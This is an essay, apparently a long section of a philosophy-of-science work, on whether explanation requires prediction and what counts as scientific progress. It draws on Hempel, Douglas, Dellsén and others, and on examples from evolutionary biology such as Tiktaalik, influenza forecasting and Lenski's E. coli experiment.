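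Kitcher describes a way to reconcile the two views by treating ordinary explanations as partial information about a complete one that perhaps nobody knows. Hempel's own version of the symmetry thesis was similarly conditional. Suppose metal fatigue made a bridge collapse, and engineers know the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell. They couldn't have predicted the collapse, but Hempel said this is no counterexample, because they could have predicted it if they had known how severe the fatigue was.

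This makes the thesis very hard to dispute, but not very useful. As Salmon points out, for explanations that fit the deductive model it amounts only to the claim that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't help engineers find out whether metal fatigue was really the cause, and it gives no reason to reject the engineers' explanation just because nobody predicted the collapse.

### Atoms that decay without warning

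Hempel's reply about hidden premises assumes that such premises exist, which is often reasonable in medicine. Penicillin quickly clears up most streptococcus infections, but some strains are resistant, so a doctor who knows the strain can better predict whether the drug will work.

According to Douglas's summary, Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1959 that quantum mechanics explains single events that it also makes impossible to predict. For example, a uranium-238 atom decays when a small cluster of particles escapes from its nucleus through an energy barrier. The half-life is about 4.5 billion years, so a given atom has roughly a one in 6.5 billion chance of decaying in the next year. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, no hidden fact about the atom determines when it will decay. If it does decay next year, physicists can explain how it happened, but they couldn't have predicted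 it.

Hempel accepted that the basic laws of physics may be statistical, and that explanations based on them can be complete in their own way. But he still required an explanation to show that the event was at least reasonably likely. Physicists can show that about half of a large lump of uranium will decay in 4.5 billion years, but any single atom is very unlikely to decay next year. If one does, Hempel would have to say that nobody can explain it.

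According to Kitcher, Richard Jeffrey and Salmon both objected that some improbable events seem to have good explanations. If a coin is biased to land heads nine times out of ten, the same kind of toss, with the same bias, produces both heads and tails. If we understand how it produces the nine heads, it is hard to see what we fail to understand about the one tail. Heads is easier to forecast because it is more probable, but forecasting an event is different from understanding it.

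### Douglas's weaker requirement

Douglas reports that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. She thinks they were right to do so, but wrong to stop asking how explanation and prediction are related. According to the 1948 paper, explanations matter because they help us anticipate new events and control our surroundings. Hempel left out the paragraph containing this claim when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

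Douglas proposes the weaker requirement that a scientific explanation must help people make further predictions they can test, even if it couldn't have predicted the event it explains. They might reach these predictions by thinking through how a mechanism would behave in a slightly different situation, instead of deducing them from laws. She bases this requirement partly on J.D. Trout's argument that hindsight and overconfidence alone can make people feel they understand something. Since this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right, we need some other check.

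The explanations raised against the symmetry thesis easily meet this requirement. If untreated syphilis is the only cause of paresis, treating all 1,000 patients in time should reduce the number of cases from 100 to zero. The theory of radioactive decay gives rates that physicists can measure. If Lipton's explanation of the pilots' performance is right, the same pattern should appear when their instructors say nothing.

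The Dallas circuit also meets Douglas's requirement, since researchers used it to predict the effect of swapping Texas for California. The requirement doesn't specify how many further predictions an explanation must give, and they don't have to include the ones somebody needs for a decision.

Successful predictions aren't enough to make something a good explanation, though. A barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. In another standard example, a magician casts a spell on table salt and says that the spell made it dissolve in water. He can correctly predict that the next enchanted spoonful will dissolve, and someone has to try a spoonful without the spell to expose the mistake. The predictions therefore need to be severe tests in Mayo's sense. Douglas says in a footnote that she hopes they will be, and this addition makes her requirement much more convincing.

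### Just-so stories and one-off events

Douglas uses her requirement to rule out "just-so" stories, such as Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk. She asks what anyone could predict from them, such as whether other animals will grow trunks. Either the story gives no clear prediction, or the prediction soon fails. These are different faults, because a story that makes a false prediction has at least been tested, and Douglas's complaint is then about people who go on believing it.

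Even an explanation of a one-off event can meet the requirement. The Big Bang happened only once, but explanations of it have implications for the background radiation that astronomers can measure today. Douglas contrasts this with the claim that a fairy caused something and will never come back, from which nobody can infer anything else.

Some cases in between are harder. Suppose a gust of wind knocked over a vase a century ago and no trace of this remains. "The wind did it" is true, but we can't test it, because nobody could now tell whether it was the wind or a cat. Douglas would have to call this explanation unscientific, which sounds harsh, but she wouldn't have to call it false.

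### Is explanation just a tool?

Because Douglas calls explanation a "cognitive tool", critics could object that she values it only for the predictions it helps us make. Alberto Coffa had already complained about philosophers for whom "science is a prediction machine with pleasant, but only psychological side-effects".

Salmon once argued that even if we could predict everything, like the all-knowing demon imagined by the mathematician Laplace, we would still want explanations because they show us how the world works. Douglas doubts that the demon would have any reason to ask why. She thinks humans need explanations because our minds are limited, and explanations organise a complicated world well enough for us to see what our theories imply.

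This shows that explanations are useful, but not that usefulness is all that matters. Even if Coffa and Salmon are right that understanding is valuable for its own sake, Douglas's requirement would still make sense. Someone who wants to know how the universe began purely out of curiosity presumably wants the true answer, and needs some way to tell it from the false ones.

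## Understanding, and when more of it is progress

Some philosophers think that science makes progress whenever it enables us to understand more. An explanation that gives no forecasts may still help people understand something, so if these philosophers are right, fields that explain a lot and forecast little can make plenty of progress. But this depends on how the philosophers define "understanding", because the conclusion doesn't follow if understanding includes the ability to forecast.

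### Two definitions of understanding

Knowing a fact is often easier than understanding it. Höhl points out in *Scientific Understanding* that a person can learn that she has blond hair just by looking, but needs something more to understand why she has it.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them and meets the usual scientific standards. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. In the kinetic theory, for example, a gas consists of molecules flying about. Heating the gas in a sealed container makes them move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without calculating the new pressure, but other people may not be able to. Whether a theory is intelligible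 therefore depends partly on the skills of the people using it.

According to *Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021), someone understands a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it. A dependency model is information about what the phenomenon does and doesn't depend on. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the more the person understands.

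Dellsén's example is an object attached to a spring. Suppose someone pulls the object a distance $x$ along a table and lets go. It accelerates back at

$$a = \frac{kx}{m} - \mu g$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, $m$ is the object's mass, $\mu$ measures the friction between the object and the table, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $k$ is 20 newtons per metre, $x$ is 0.1 metres and $m$ is 0.5 kilograms, the object would accelerate at 4 metres per second squared without friction, and at about 2 if $\mu$ is 0.2. The equation also shows how to keep the object still, which is to cover the table with something rough enough to raise $\mu$ to about 0.41. And it shows what makes no difference. The object's volume doesn't appear in it, and friction reduces the acceleration of heavy and light objects by the same amount.

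De Regt and Dieks define understanding by what scientists can do with a theory, which allows for understanding through a false theory. On Dellsén's definition, a model that badly misrepresents the dependencies provides no understanding, however easy it is to use.

### The feeling of understanding

Neither definition mentions the feeling that something makes sense, which, as Trout argued, two well-known biases can produce on their own.

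Hindsight can make the same background seem to lead naturally to different outcomes. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that the British had won, told others that the war had ended differently, and told a third group nothing about the outcome. He then asked them all how likely each outcome had been. On average, people who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who had been told none.

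The other bias is overconfidence. People who are sure of an answer are wrong more often than they expect. Someone who hears a plausible explanation of a known event is therefore likely to feel they understand it, even if the explanation is false.

De Regt replied that understanding is not the same as the feeling of understanding. This seems right, because we can test whether someone has an ability. We can ask a student who claims to understand the spring what would happen with a heavier object, and one who has only memorised the equation may not be able to answer. Dellsén makes a similar point about the flagpole in *Scientific Progress*, the 2016 paper that first set out his account. A person may know all the facts from which the shadow's length follows and still not see why it is that long.

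However, this kind of test may show only that the student understands the theory. To find out whether the theory is right about springs, someone has to attach a heavier object and observe what happens.

### Five accounts of scientific progress

Philosophers usually use "scientific progress" to mean improvement in how science represents the world. More funding may lead to such progress, but it isn't progress in this sense.

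On an account associated with Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto, science makes progress when its theories get closer to the truth. A new theory can do this by correcting a mistake in the old one or by adding a truth the old one left out. For example, John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible, J.J. Thomson's model added electrons, and Ernest Rutherford's concentrated the positive charge in a nucleus. Dellsén points out in *The Noetic Approach* that each model improved on the last, though none was close to fully accurate.

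Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science makes progress when it accumulates knowledge, which requires justification as well as truth. Sterpetti's *The Noetic Account of Scientific Progress and the Factivity of Understanding* describes Bird's thought experiment about a community that forms its scientific beliefs by a method such as astrology and gets them right by luck. Someone then persuades everyone that the method is unreliable, and they give up these beliefs. They now have fewer true beliefs, so they seem to have moved away from the truth. Bird thinks they have made progress, because the beliefs they gave up were never knowledge.

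Larry Laudan held that science makes progress by solving problems, or by showing that a problem is less important than it seemed. The problem doesn't have to be about anything real, as long as scientists at the time think it is, and their own research tradition determines what counts as a solution. Bird objected with one of Laudan's examples. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme and his contemporaries believed that hot goat's blood would split diamonds. If Oresme had found a theory that implied this, Laudan would have to call it progress, and a later proof that the theory couldn't work would be a step backwards. Laudan wanted a standard that scientists could apply at the time, but that doesn't seem a good enough reason to accept these conclusions.

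Imre Lakatos assessed whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories with the same core assumptions, such as Newton's laws. When an observation doesn't fit, scientists keep the core and adjust other assumptions. Lakatos thought a programme was progressive only if these adjustments kept leading to novel predictions and some of those predictions came true. He called a programme degenerating if scientists only adjusted their theories to fit facts that had already turned up. One of his examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back in 1758.

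Dellsén argues that science makes progress on a topic when published research enables people to understand it better. These people may be scientists, engineers, doctors or policy makers. The research must be published because a company that keeps its results secret may still improve its own employees' understanding, and Dellsén doesn't want an account of progress to encourage such secrecy.

The main argument for preferring this account to Bird's is that scientists can gain understanding without gaining knowledge. In 1905, Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, small particles in a liquid should move visibly under a microscope. He thought this might be the "Brownian motion" that others had already observed, but wrote that he had too little information to judge. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. So, according to Dellsén, Einstein didn't know that his theory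 was true or that the motion he described was real, but his paper was obviously progress.

Bird might reply that Einstein did learn that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. But Oresme could have had the same kind of knowledge about goat's blood and diamonds, and Bird denies that this would have been progress.

Knowledge can also increase when understanding doesn't. Around Berlin, births outside hospitals rose along with the number of storks, though neither number depends on the other. Sterpetti uses a mathematical result to show how common such meaningless patterns are. Any row of nine 0s and 1s must have the same digit in three evenly spaced places. The eight digits 01100110 avoid this, but adding either digit to the end creates the pattern. In the same way, a large enough database must contain correlations, whatever the data are about. Listing many of them would add a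 lot to knowledge but almost nothing to understanding.

### The bridge again

Suppose a bridge collapses, and engineers correctly trace it to a fatigue crack in one steel pin. They can say that the bridge would have stood if someone had replaced the pin. But nobody knows how many other bridges have such cracks or how fast the cracks grow, so the engineers can't say when another bridge will fall or how likely that is.

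Bird, Popper and Niiniluoto could all count this as progress, because the engineers have discovered a truth and have good evidence for it. Popper and Niiniluoto would find this harder if everybody already knew about the crack and accepted the relevant laws, and the engineers only worked out how these led to the collapse. The engineers' conclusion would then follow logically from what people already accepted, so Dellsén argues that it would bring nobody's theories closer to the truth. He sees this as a flaw in Popper and Niiniluoto's account, since much of science consists of applying old theories to new cases. Bird could say that the engineers gained knowledge of how the facts were connected.

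Laudan would count the explanation as progress if engineers regarded the collapse as a problem and the explanation as a solution. But he would also count an explanation that blamed the wrong pin, as long as it met the engineers' standards.

Dellsén would count it once the engineers publish it, because it shows what the collapse depended on.

Lakatos is the only one of the five who makes prediction a condition of progress. If the engineers built their explanation to fit facts they already had, and it led to nothing new, he wouldn't count it as progress even if it were true. But the novel predictions he requires don't have to be forecasts. If the theory of metal fatigue implies that the broken pin should have certain marks on it, and the engineers then find these marks in the wreckage, they have made a successful prediction about something that had already happened.

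### How much prediction does Dellsén require?

In 2016, Dellsén defined partly understanding a thing as grasping how to correctly "explain and/or predict" some aspects of it. Either explanation or prediction is enough for partial understanding, but complete understanding requires both. Someone who can predict the weather from many different barometer readings has some understanding of the weather, even if they have no idea why the method works.

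But "grasp" implies a kind of prediction. Dellsén, following Stephen Grimm, takes it to include the ability to anticipate how some parts of a system would behave if other parts were different. The engineers therefore need to be able to say what would have happened if the pin had been sound. This resembles an interventional prediction and is not a forecast.

The 2021 definition mentions neither explanation nor prediction, and Dellsén now describes prediction as one of the benefits of understanding. But the definition still requires claims about what would happen if things were different, because a dependency model relates variables, such as mass and distance, that could have had other values. In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén says the change makes little difference to which cases count. The same passage describes the old definition as requiring people to explain *and* reliably predict, which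 is stricter than what the 2016 paper says.

The two versions seem to disagree about random events. In the 2016 version, completely understanding something meant being able to explain and predict every aspect of it, so nobody could completely understand the decay of a uranium atom, because nobody can predict when it will happen. In the 2021 version, Dellsén says that we can also increase our understanding by learning that something has no explanation, or that it doesn't depend on some other thing. A physicist who knows that nothing determines when the atom decays isn't missing part of the model, but the engineers are, because they don't know how fast cracks grow. Being unable to predict something is therefore sometimes, but not always, a sign of incomplete understanding.

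Dellsén's account supports the idea of progress without forecasts, but it still requires claims about what would have been different. A story about the past that gives no idea of what would have happened without the supposed cause provides no understanding on either definition. Douglas's requirement that an explanation must help people make further testable predictions is stricter, since nobody can go back and replace the pin to test whether the bridge would have stood.

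By Dellsén's standard, the Dallas circuit is progress if it accurately shows what the model's answer depended on, even though it doesn't predict what the model will do.

### Can people understand what they don't know?

Dellsén thinks understanding requires neither belief nor justification. Someone can understand a phenomenon through a theory they merely accept, meaning they treat it as true for a particular purpose.

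Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, imagines a researcher who reports that low folic acid intake during pregnancy increases the risk of premature birth. In her data, 20 of the 50 women who took little folic acid had premature babies, compared with 4 of the 50 who took more. A journal's editors ask whether these women are real. She replies that she doesn't believe they are, but accepts that they are for the purpose of explanation. The editors would naturally suspect fraud.

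In reply, Dellsén's *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge* describes a deeply religious biologist who can't bring herself to believe in natural selection, but recognises the evidence for it and uses it in her work. Her colleagues should ask whether her acceptance is based on good evidence and sound methods, not whether she believes the theory. This is a good answer about belief, but it also suggests that the folic acid researcher is alarming because she seems to have no evidence that her patients exist.

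Park defends Bird's account against the Einstein example by extending it to count gaining a means to knowledge as progress. Einstein's paper would then qualify because it helped Jean Perrin establish the existence of molecules a few years later. Dellsén objects that this counts too much as progress. Suppose a funding agency doubles the budget of evolutionary biology on the condition that biologists give up natural selection for intelligent design. If the money eventually led to new knowledge, Park would have to call the whole episode progress. Park (2019), in *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress*, replies that giving up natural selection and receiving the money are separate events. The first is a step backwards, and the second is not the kind of change that an account of progress has to judge.

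Park also argues that Dellsén can't explain why failures are valuable. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why so many mothers were dying in one division of a Vienna hospital. He tested five false hypotheses before finding the cause, material from corpses in the autopsy room. Park thinks Semmelweis made progress by ruling out the five, even though none of them explained or predicted anything. This seems to be a problem for Dellsén's 2016 definition but not for the 2021 one, because learning what the deaths did not depend on also improves a dependency model.

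Another of Park's examples is a project to explain why each of a million people has exactly the number of hairs they have. The project would increase understanding, but no funding agency would pay for it. Dellsén answers that it would increase knowledge too, so the example is equally awkward for Bird. That is fair, but then neither account gives us a way to tell which topics are worth understanding. Dellsén deliberately leaves this question aside. On his account, understanding either COVID-19 or why some people can't stand the sound of chewing would be progress, and he doesn't say how much more the first one matters.

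Park's more serious worry is that understanding without belief or justification would be no different from understanding fiction. For example, one child tells another that Batman could beat Superman by carrying kryptonite, and the other says "I understand". Dellsén can exclude this case, because a dependency model has to be accurate and Batman isn't real. But Park (2017), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, also argues that if understanding requires no justification, we can't infer anything about the world from what we understand.

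Dellsén more or less accepts this as a point about practice. Without confirmation, we couldn't tell an accurate model from inaccurate ones, so we would rarely use it. So an explanation can be progress before anyone has good reason to rely on it, but someone deciding whether to reopen a bridge needs that reason too.

Emmerson (2022), in *Understanding and scientific progress*, denies that a person can have either understanding or knowledge without the other. Dellsén gives three examples in which people supposedly understand something without the justification that knowledge requires. Emmerson argues that each example is unclear, and that the person could be read as having both knowledge and understanding or as having neither. Emmerson thinks "neither" is generally the better description. If this also applies to Einstein, he didn't yet understand Brownian motion in 1905.

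One could reply that the argument is partly about the word "understanding". Dellsén says that readers who think understanding requires justification can replace the term with "understanding-sans-justification" and ask whether an increase in that is progress. The history of genetics suggests that it can be. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a mechanism of inheritance between 1868 and 1892, and all three were badly wrong. When Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed in 1902–1904 that chromosomes carry inherited traits, this record was a reason to doubt them too. If the doubt was strong enough, nobody could yet know that they were right. But it would be odd to deny that their theory was progress because earlier theories had failed.

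Emmerson's objection makes little difference to whether progress requires forecasts. The engineers have good evidence about the pin, so they both know and understand why the bridge fell, but they still can't predict when the next one will fall.

### Can false theories give understanding?

The usual derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide. Physicists know that they do, and can derive the law without this assumption. Dellsén thinks they keep it because it vividly shows that collisions make no difference to the law. Philosophers also ask about deliberate falsehoods in other sciences, as Mazviita Chirimuuta does about idealised models of the brain.

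Dellsén (2016) allows such falsehoods as long as the parts of a theory essential to its explanations and predictions are true. Sterpetti argues that this condition causes a problem in physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both extremely successful, but most physicists and philosophers think they contradict each other. If so, at least one of them is false, perhaps in its essential parts. Dellsén would then have to say either that an essentially false theory can give understanding, or that one of the two most successful theories in physics has never given us any. If we waited for physicists to find out which theory is false, we couldn't say today whether either was progress.

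Sterpetti considers repairing Dellsén's account with Collin Rice's argument that a false model can still give true information about what is possible and which features would make a difference. Sterpetti rejects this repair because it seems to commit Dellsén to controversial views about what possibilities are.

The part of Sterpetti's argument about waiting is not very convincing, because something can be progress before anyone can tell that it is. Park makes the same distinction in defending Bird's account, comparing progress to truth, since a statement can be true even if nobody has enough evidence to check it.

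The 2021 definition also makes the contradiction less of a problem, because it is about models of particular phenomena and allows degrees of accuracy. General relativity could give a fairly accurate model of what Mercury's orbit depends on, and quantum mechanics a fairly accurate model of what the decay of uranium depends on, even if the two theories can't both be true of everything. Similarly, Newton explained orbits by a force, which Einstein replaced with the curvature of space and time. But in both theories, a planet's orbit depends on the sun's mass and hardly at all on the planet's, so people who learned this from Newton understood something about orbits.

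## Evolutionary biology: explaining the past, forecasting a little

Biologists can explain why whales live in the sea but have to come up for air. Their ancestors were land mammals. But nobody can predict what whales will look like in ten million years, or whether they will still exist. If scientific progress required forecasts like these, evolutionary biology would have made almost no progress.

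### Scriven's flood

Scriven's 1959 attack on the symmetry thesis relied heavily on evolution. He imagined a sudden flood in a dry region, where only the animals that happen to be able to swim survive. Their ability to swim explains their survival. A biologist who had studied them beforehand could have said that swimmers would do better in a flood, but this is no use as a forecast unless someone can also forecast the flood. Douglas reports that Scriven concluded the purpose of evolutionary biology was to explain, not to predict.

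The example shows that a good evolutionary explanation can be useless for forecasting, but evolutionary theory still yields some predictions. The claim that swimmers survive floods better is one, and biologists can test it wherever a flood happens.

### Why long-range forecasts fail

Chance processes within populations, as well as unforeseen floods, make evolution hard to predict. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) contrast these processes with natural selection, which tends to push similar populations in similar directions. One chance process is mutation, since nobody can tell which part of an organism's DNA will change next. Another is genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by luck. Drift can wipe out even a helpful mutation while only a few individuals carry it. In 1927, J.B.S. Haldane calculated that in a large population,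 a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of surviving. A mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring therefore has about a 98% chance of dying out.

Changing environments limit forecasts too. For a single generation, biologists can often use the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the animals that breed differ from the population's average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring can inherit, and $R$ is the expected change in the next generation. If the finches that survive a drought have beaks 0.5 millimetres deeper than average, and $h^2$ is 0.8, their offspring's beaks should be 0.4 millimetres deeper than the old average. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* mentions Peter and Rosemary Grant's work on Galápagos finches as a case where biologists tested evolutionary hypotheses by prediction. The Grants found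 that short-term predictions of this kind worked well, but they could measure $S$ only after the drought, when they knew which birds had survived. In 2002, after 30 years of measurements on one island, they reported that nobody could have predicted at the start what the finches would be like at the end, because conditions there kept changing.

Earlier accidents matter as well. Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that if we replayed the history of life, nothing like humans would be likely to evolve again. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way early accidents could change later evolution. Some mutations help only organisms that already have certain others, so a population that happens to lack these can't take the same path.

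Simon Conway Morris disagrees with Gould. In *Evolution* (2010), he points to many cases where separate lineages arrived at the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming. Blount and colleagues give an example where the solutions only partly match. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and aye-ayes use their fingers because they inherited different body parts. A biologist might have predicted that some animal would eat the grubs, but not how it would reach them.

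### A fish in the right rock

Novel predictions are often easier to make about the past. The palaeontologists Ted Daeschler and Neil Shubin wanted to know how fish gave rise to tetrapods, the group of four-limbed animals that includes frogs, dinosaurs and humans. The oldest known skeletons with limbs were about 365 million years old, and some older fish shared a few of their features. If tetrapods had descended from such fish, intermediate animals should have lived shortly before 365 million years ago.

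Daeschler says in a Macmillan biology textbook that his team "predicted something like *Tiktaalik*," an animal that lived about 375 million years ago. It had scales and fins like a fish, but it also had a neck, broad overlapping ribs and a wrist joint inside each front fin. In PBS's *Fossil Discovery May Link Life on Land and Water*, he explains how the team chose where to look. They wanted North American rocks of the right age that had formed in shallow streams, and they learned that there were some on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. They searched there for four summers and made their best finds in the last one.

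Cleland argues in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that predictions about the past are usually too vague for their success or failure to settle much, and that scientists rarely reject a historical hypothesis because a prediction failed. She is right about failure here, because fossils are rare and four summers without a find would not have persuaded anyone that tetrapods didn't come from fish. But a successful prediction can be strong evidence. Suppose the chance of finding such an animal was 20% if tetrapods descended from fish and 0.1% if they didn't. By Bayes' theorem, finding one multiplies the odds in favour of descent from fish by $0.2/0.001 = 200$. Finding nothing multiplies them by $0.8/0.999$, or about 0.8.

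Finding *Tiktaalik* didn't confirm every assumption behind the search. In 2010, palaeontologists in Poland reported what seem to be footprints of limbed animals (tetrapods), many millions of years older than *Tiktaalik*. Some researchers doubt that tetrapods made them. If tetrapods did, *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of the intermediate type, and Daeschler and Shubin were right about the kind of animal they would find but dated the transition too late.

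### Next year's influenza

Choosing an influenza vaccine requires forecasting how the virus will evolve. According to *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024), experts decide whether to update the vaccine about nine months before the flu season, so they have to judge which strains will be common when the season begins.

In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model for this, which covers the H3N2 type of influenza. It concerns haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus. Mutations at the places where antibodies attach can help the virus escape people's immunity, while the model treats mutations elsewhere in the protein as harmful. The model combines these two effects into a fitness $f_i$ for each strain. If $x_i$ is the strain's share of infections this year, its descendants' expected share next year is

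$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{f_j}}$$

For example, if one of two strains has 20% of infections and a fitness of 1, and the other has a fitness of 0, the first strain's share should rise to about 40%. This forecast comes from an explanation, since the model accounts for why some strains spread. It is modest because it ranks existing strains but doesn't predict which new mutations will appear.

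Łuksza and Lässig tested the model on past seasons, forecasting each one from earlier data only. The geneticist Bazykin (2014) called the predictions surprisingly good for such simple assumptions, but he questioned some of those assumptions, including that mutations outside the sites where antibodies bind harm the virus. Testing on past seasons is easier than forecasting live, because modellers who know roughly what happened can choose assumptions that fit it.

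Later work has had mixed results. *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* found that forecasts a year ahead improved when they included laboratory measurements of how well antibodies against one strain recognise another. But in 2021, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that how common a single mutation already was best predicted whether it would take over. Knowing that it lay at an antibody site added little. One popular method still picked good vaccine candidates, mainly because it favoured typical strains, which tend to resemble future strains more than other strains do on average. A forecast can therefore be useful even if the explanation behind it is partly wrong. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* lists models of strain fitness among the methods now used to choose vaccines.

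### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and gave them all the same food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold. The regrowth takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, generations. The populations have passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. The laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

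Because the conditions stay the same, any differences between the populations must come from chance and history. The populations have evolved alike in many ways. All 12 grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor, and many of the same genes have changed, though rarely through the same mutation.

The big exception involves citrate. The flasks contain about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began feeding on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after 65,000 generations.

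Citrate use may have required only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of the population. Recent samples should evolve citrate use more often than old ones if earlier mutations mattered, and equally often if a single rare mutation was enough.

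| Replay | Cultures | New citrate users | Earliest sample that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | generation 30,500 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | generation 32,000 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days, many more cells | 2,800 | 8 | generation 20,000 |

The ancestor and the samples from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users. The largest replay wasn't conclusive alone, since a result like its own would occur about 8% of the time if the age of the sample made no difference. For all three replays combined, the figure is below 0.01%.

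Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then worked out what had happened in the DNA. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when there is oxygen. In the citrate users, a duplication had placed a copy of this gene next to a switch that is on when there is oxygen. If this was the cause, adding the new arrangement should give bacteria the ability to grow on citrate, and losing it should take the ability away. When the team inserted the arrangement into a bacterium from the same population that couldn't use citrate, the bacterium began to grow on citrate, though very weakly. They also found 13 descendants of a citrate user that had lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the duplication. When given many copies of the arrangement, the original ancestor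 grew poorly on citrate, while a bacterium from the later population grew well. This suggests that the earlier mutations made the new arrangement work better.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, gave another reason why citrate use took so long to evolve. It would have helped the ancestor slightly, but early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose.

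In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that citrate use depended on a rare history. When they grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, it evolved the ability to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of DNA change. The ability also evolved within a week or two in Lenski's medium when they transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. They used a different strain, and they think all 12 of Lenski's populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had used it too.

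These results show that citrate use is not hard to evolve in general. But they don't explain why, under Lenski's own conditions, recent samples evolved it and early ones didn't. So history mattered in his flasks but may matter much less with another strain or schedule. Somebody could also test the prediction about the other strain.

Other experiments give a rough idea of what is predictable. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations in the same conditions usually evolved in broadly the same direction, especially in how well they survived and reproduced, but varied more in their genes. The more their earlier histories differed, the less likely they were to end up alike.

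### When is an adaptation just a story?

In 1979, Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many biologists of accepting explanations because they were plausible. A biologist would pick a trait, guess what it was good for, and conclude that natural selection had produced it for that purpose. If the explanation failed, the biologist would try another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to the decorated triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Putting a round dome on arches creates these spaces, although the decoration fits them so well that they might seem to exist for its sake. A trait may likewise be a by-product of something else, or it may result from drift.

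One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. While the males of two pairs were away, Barash placed a stuffed male near each nest, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the stuffed bird at first and less so each time after that. Barash explained this as an adaptation, since a rival is a greater threat to a male's paternity before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have learned that the bird was stuffed. Barash could have checked this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team then did a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds and didn't find the same behaviour, but they proposed a new adaptive story that covered both results.

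Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what a trait is for has often led to discoveries. William Harvey, for example, asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr also thought it was reasonable to try another adaptive explanation when one fails, because biologists who attribute a trait to chance too early will stop looking. This is a fair defence of looking for adaptations, and scientists in other fields also try one hypothesis after another. But it doesn't justify accepting the latest hypothesis without testing it.

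Some adaptive hypotheses make predictions precise enough to fail. Geoff Parker studied dung flies, whose males fertilise more of a female's eggs the longer they mate, but then have less time to find other females. If $g(t)$ is the share of eggs a male fertilises in $t$ minutes, and $T$ is the time he spends finding a female and guarding her while she lays, selection should favour the $t$ that maximises

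$$\frac{g(t)}{T + t}$$

Parker measured these quantities and calculated that the best time was about 41 minutes. The real average was about 36. This is impressive, since the calculation could easily have given 10 minutes or two hours. But adding a further assumption just to get the answer down to 36 would be the sort of fudging Lipton warned about, unless someone also tested that assumption on something else.

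Biologists can also test an explanation by altering the trait it explains. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long, perhaps because females prefer long tails. In 1982, Malte Andersson shortened some males' tails and glued the extra feathers onto others. He also cut some tails and reglued them at their original length, to check whether the procedure itself made a difference. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new females.

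When a trait is hard to alter, biologists can compare species. Female chimpanzees usually mate with several males, whose sperm then compete, while a female gorilla usually mates with one. Chimpanzees should have larger testes than gorillas if large testes are an adaptation to this competition, but smaller ones if testes grow in proportion to the body. A chimpanzee's testes weigh about 120 grams and a gorilla's about 30, although the gorilla is several times heavier. The same pattern appears across many other primates, so the difference between chimpanzees and gorillas is unlikely to be a coincidence.

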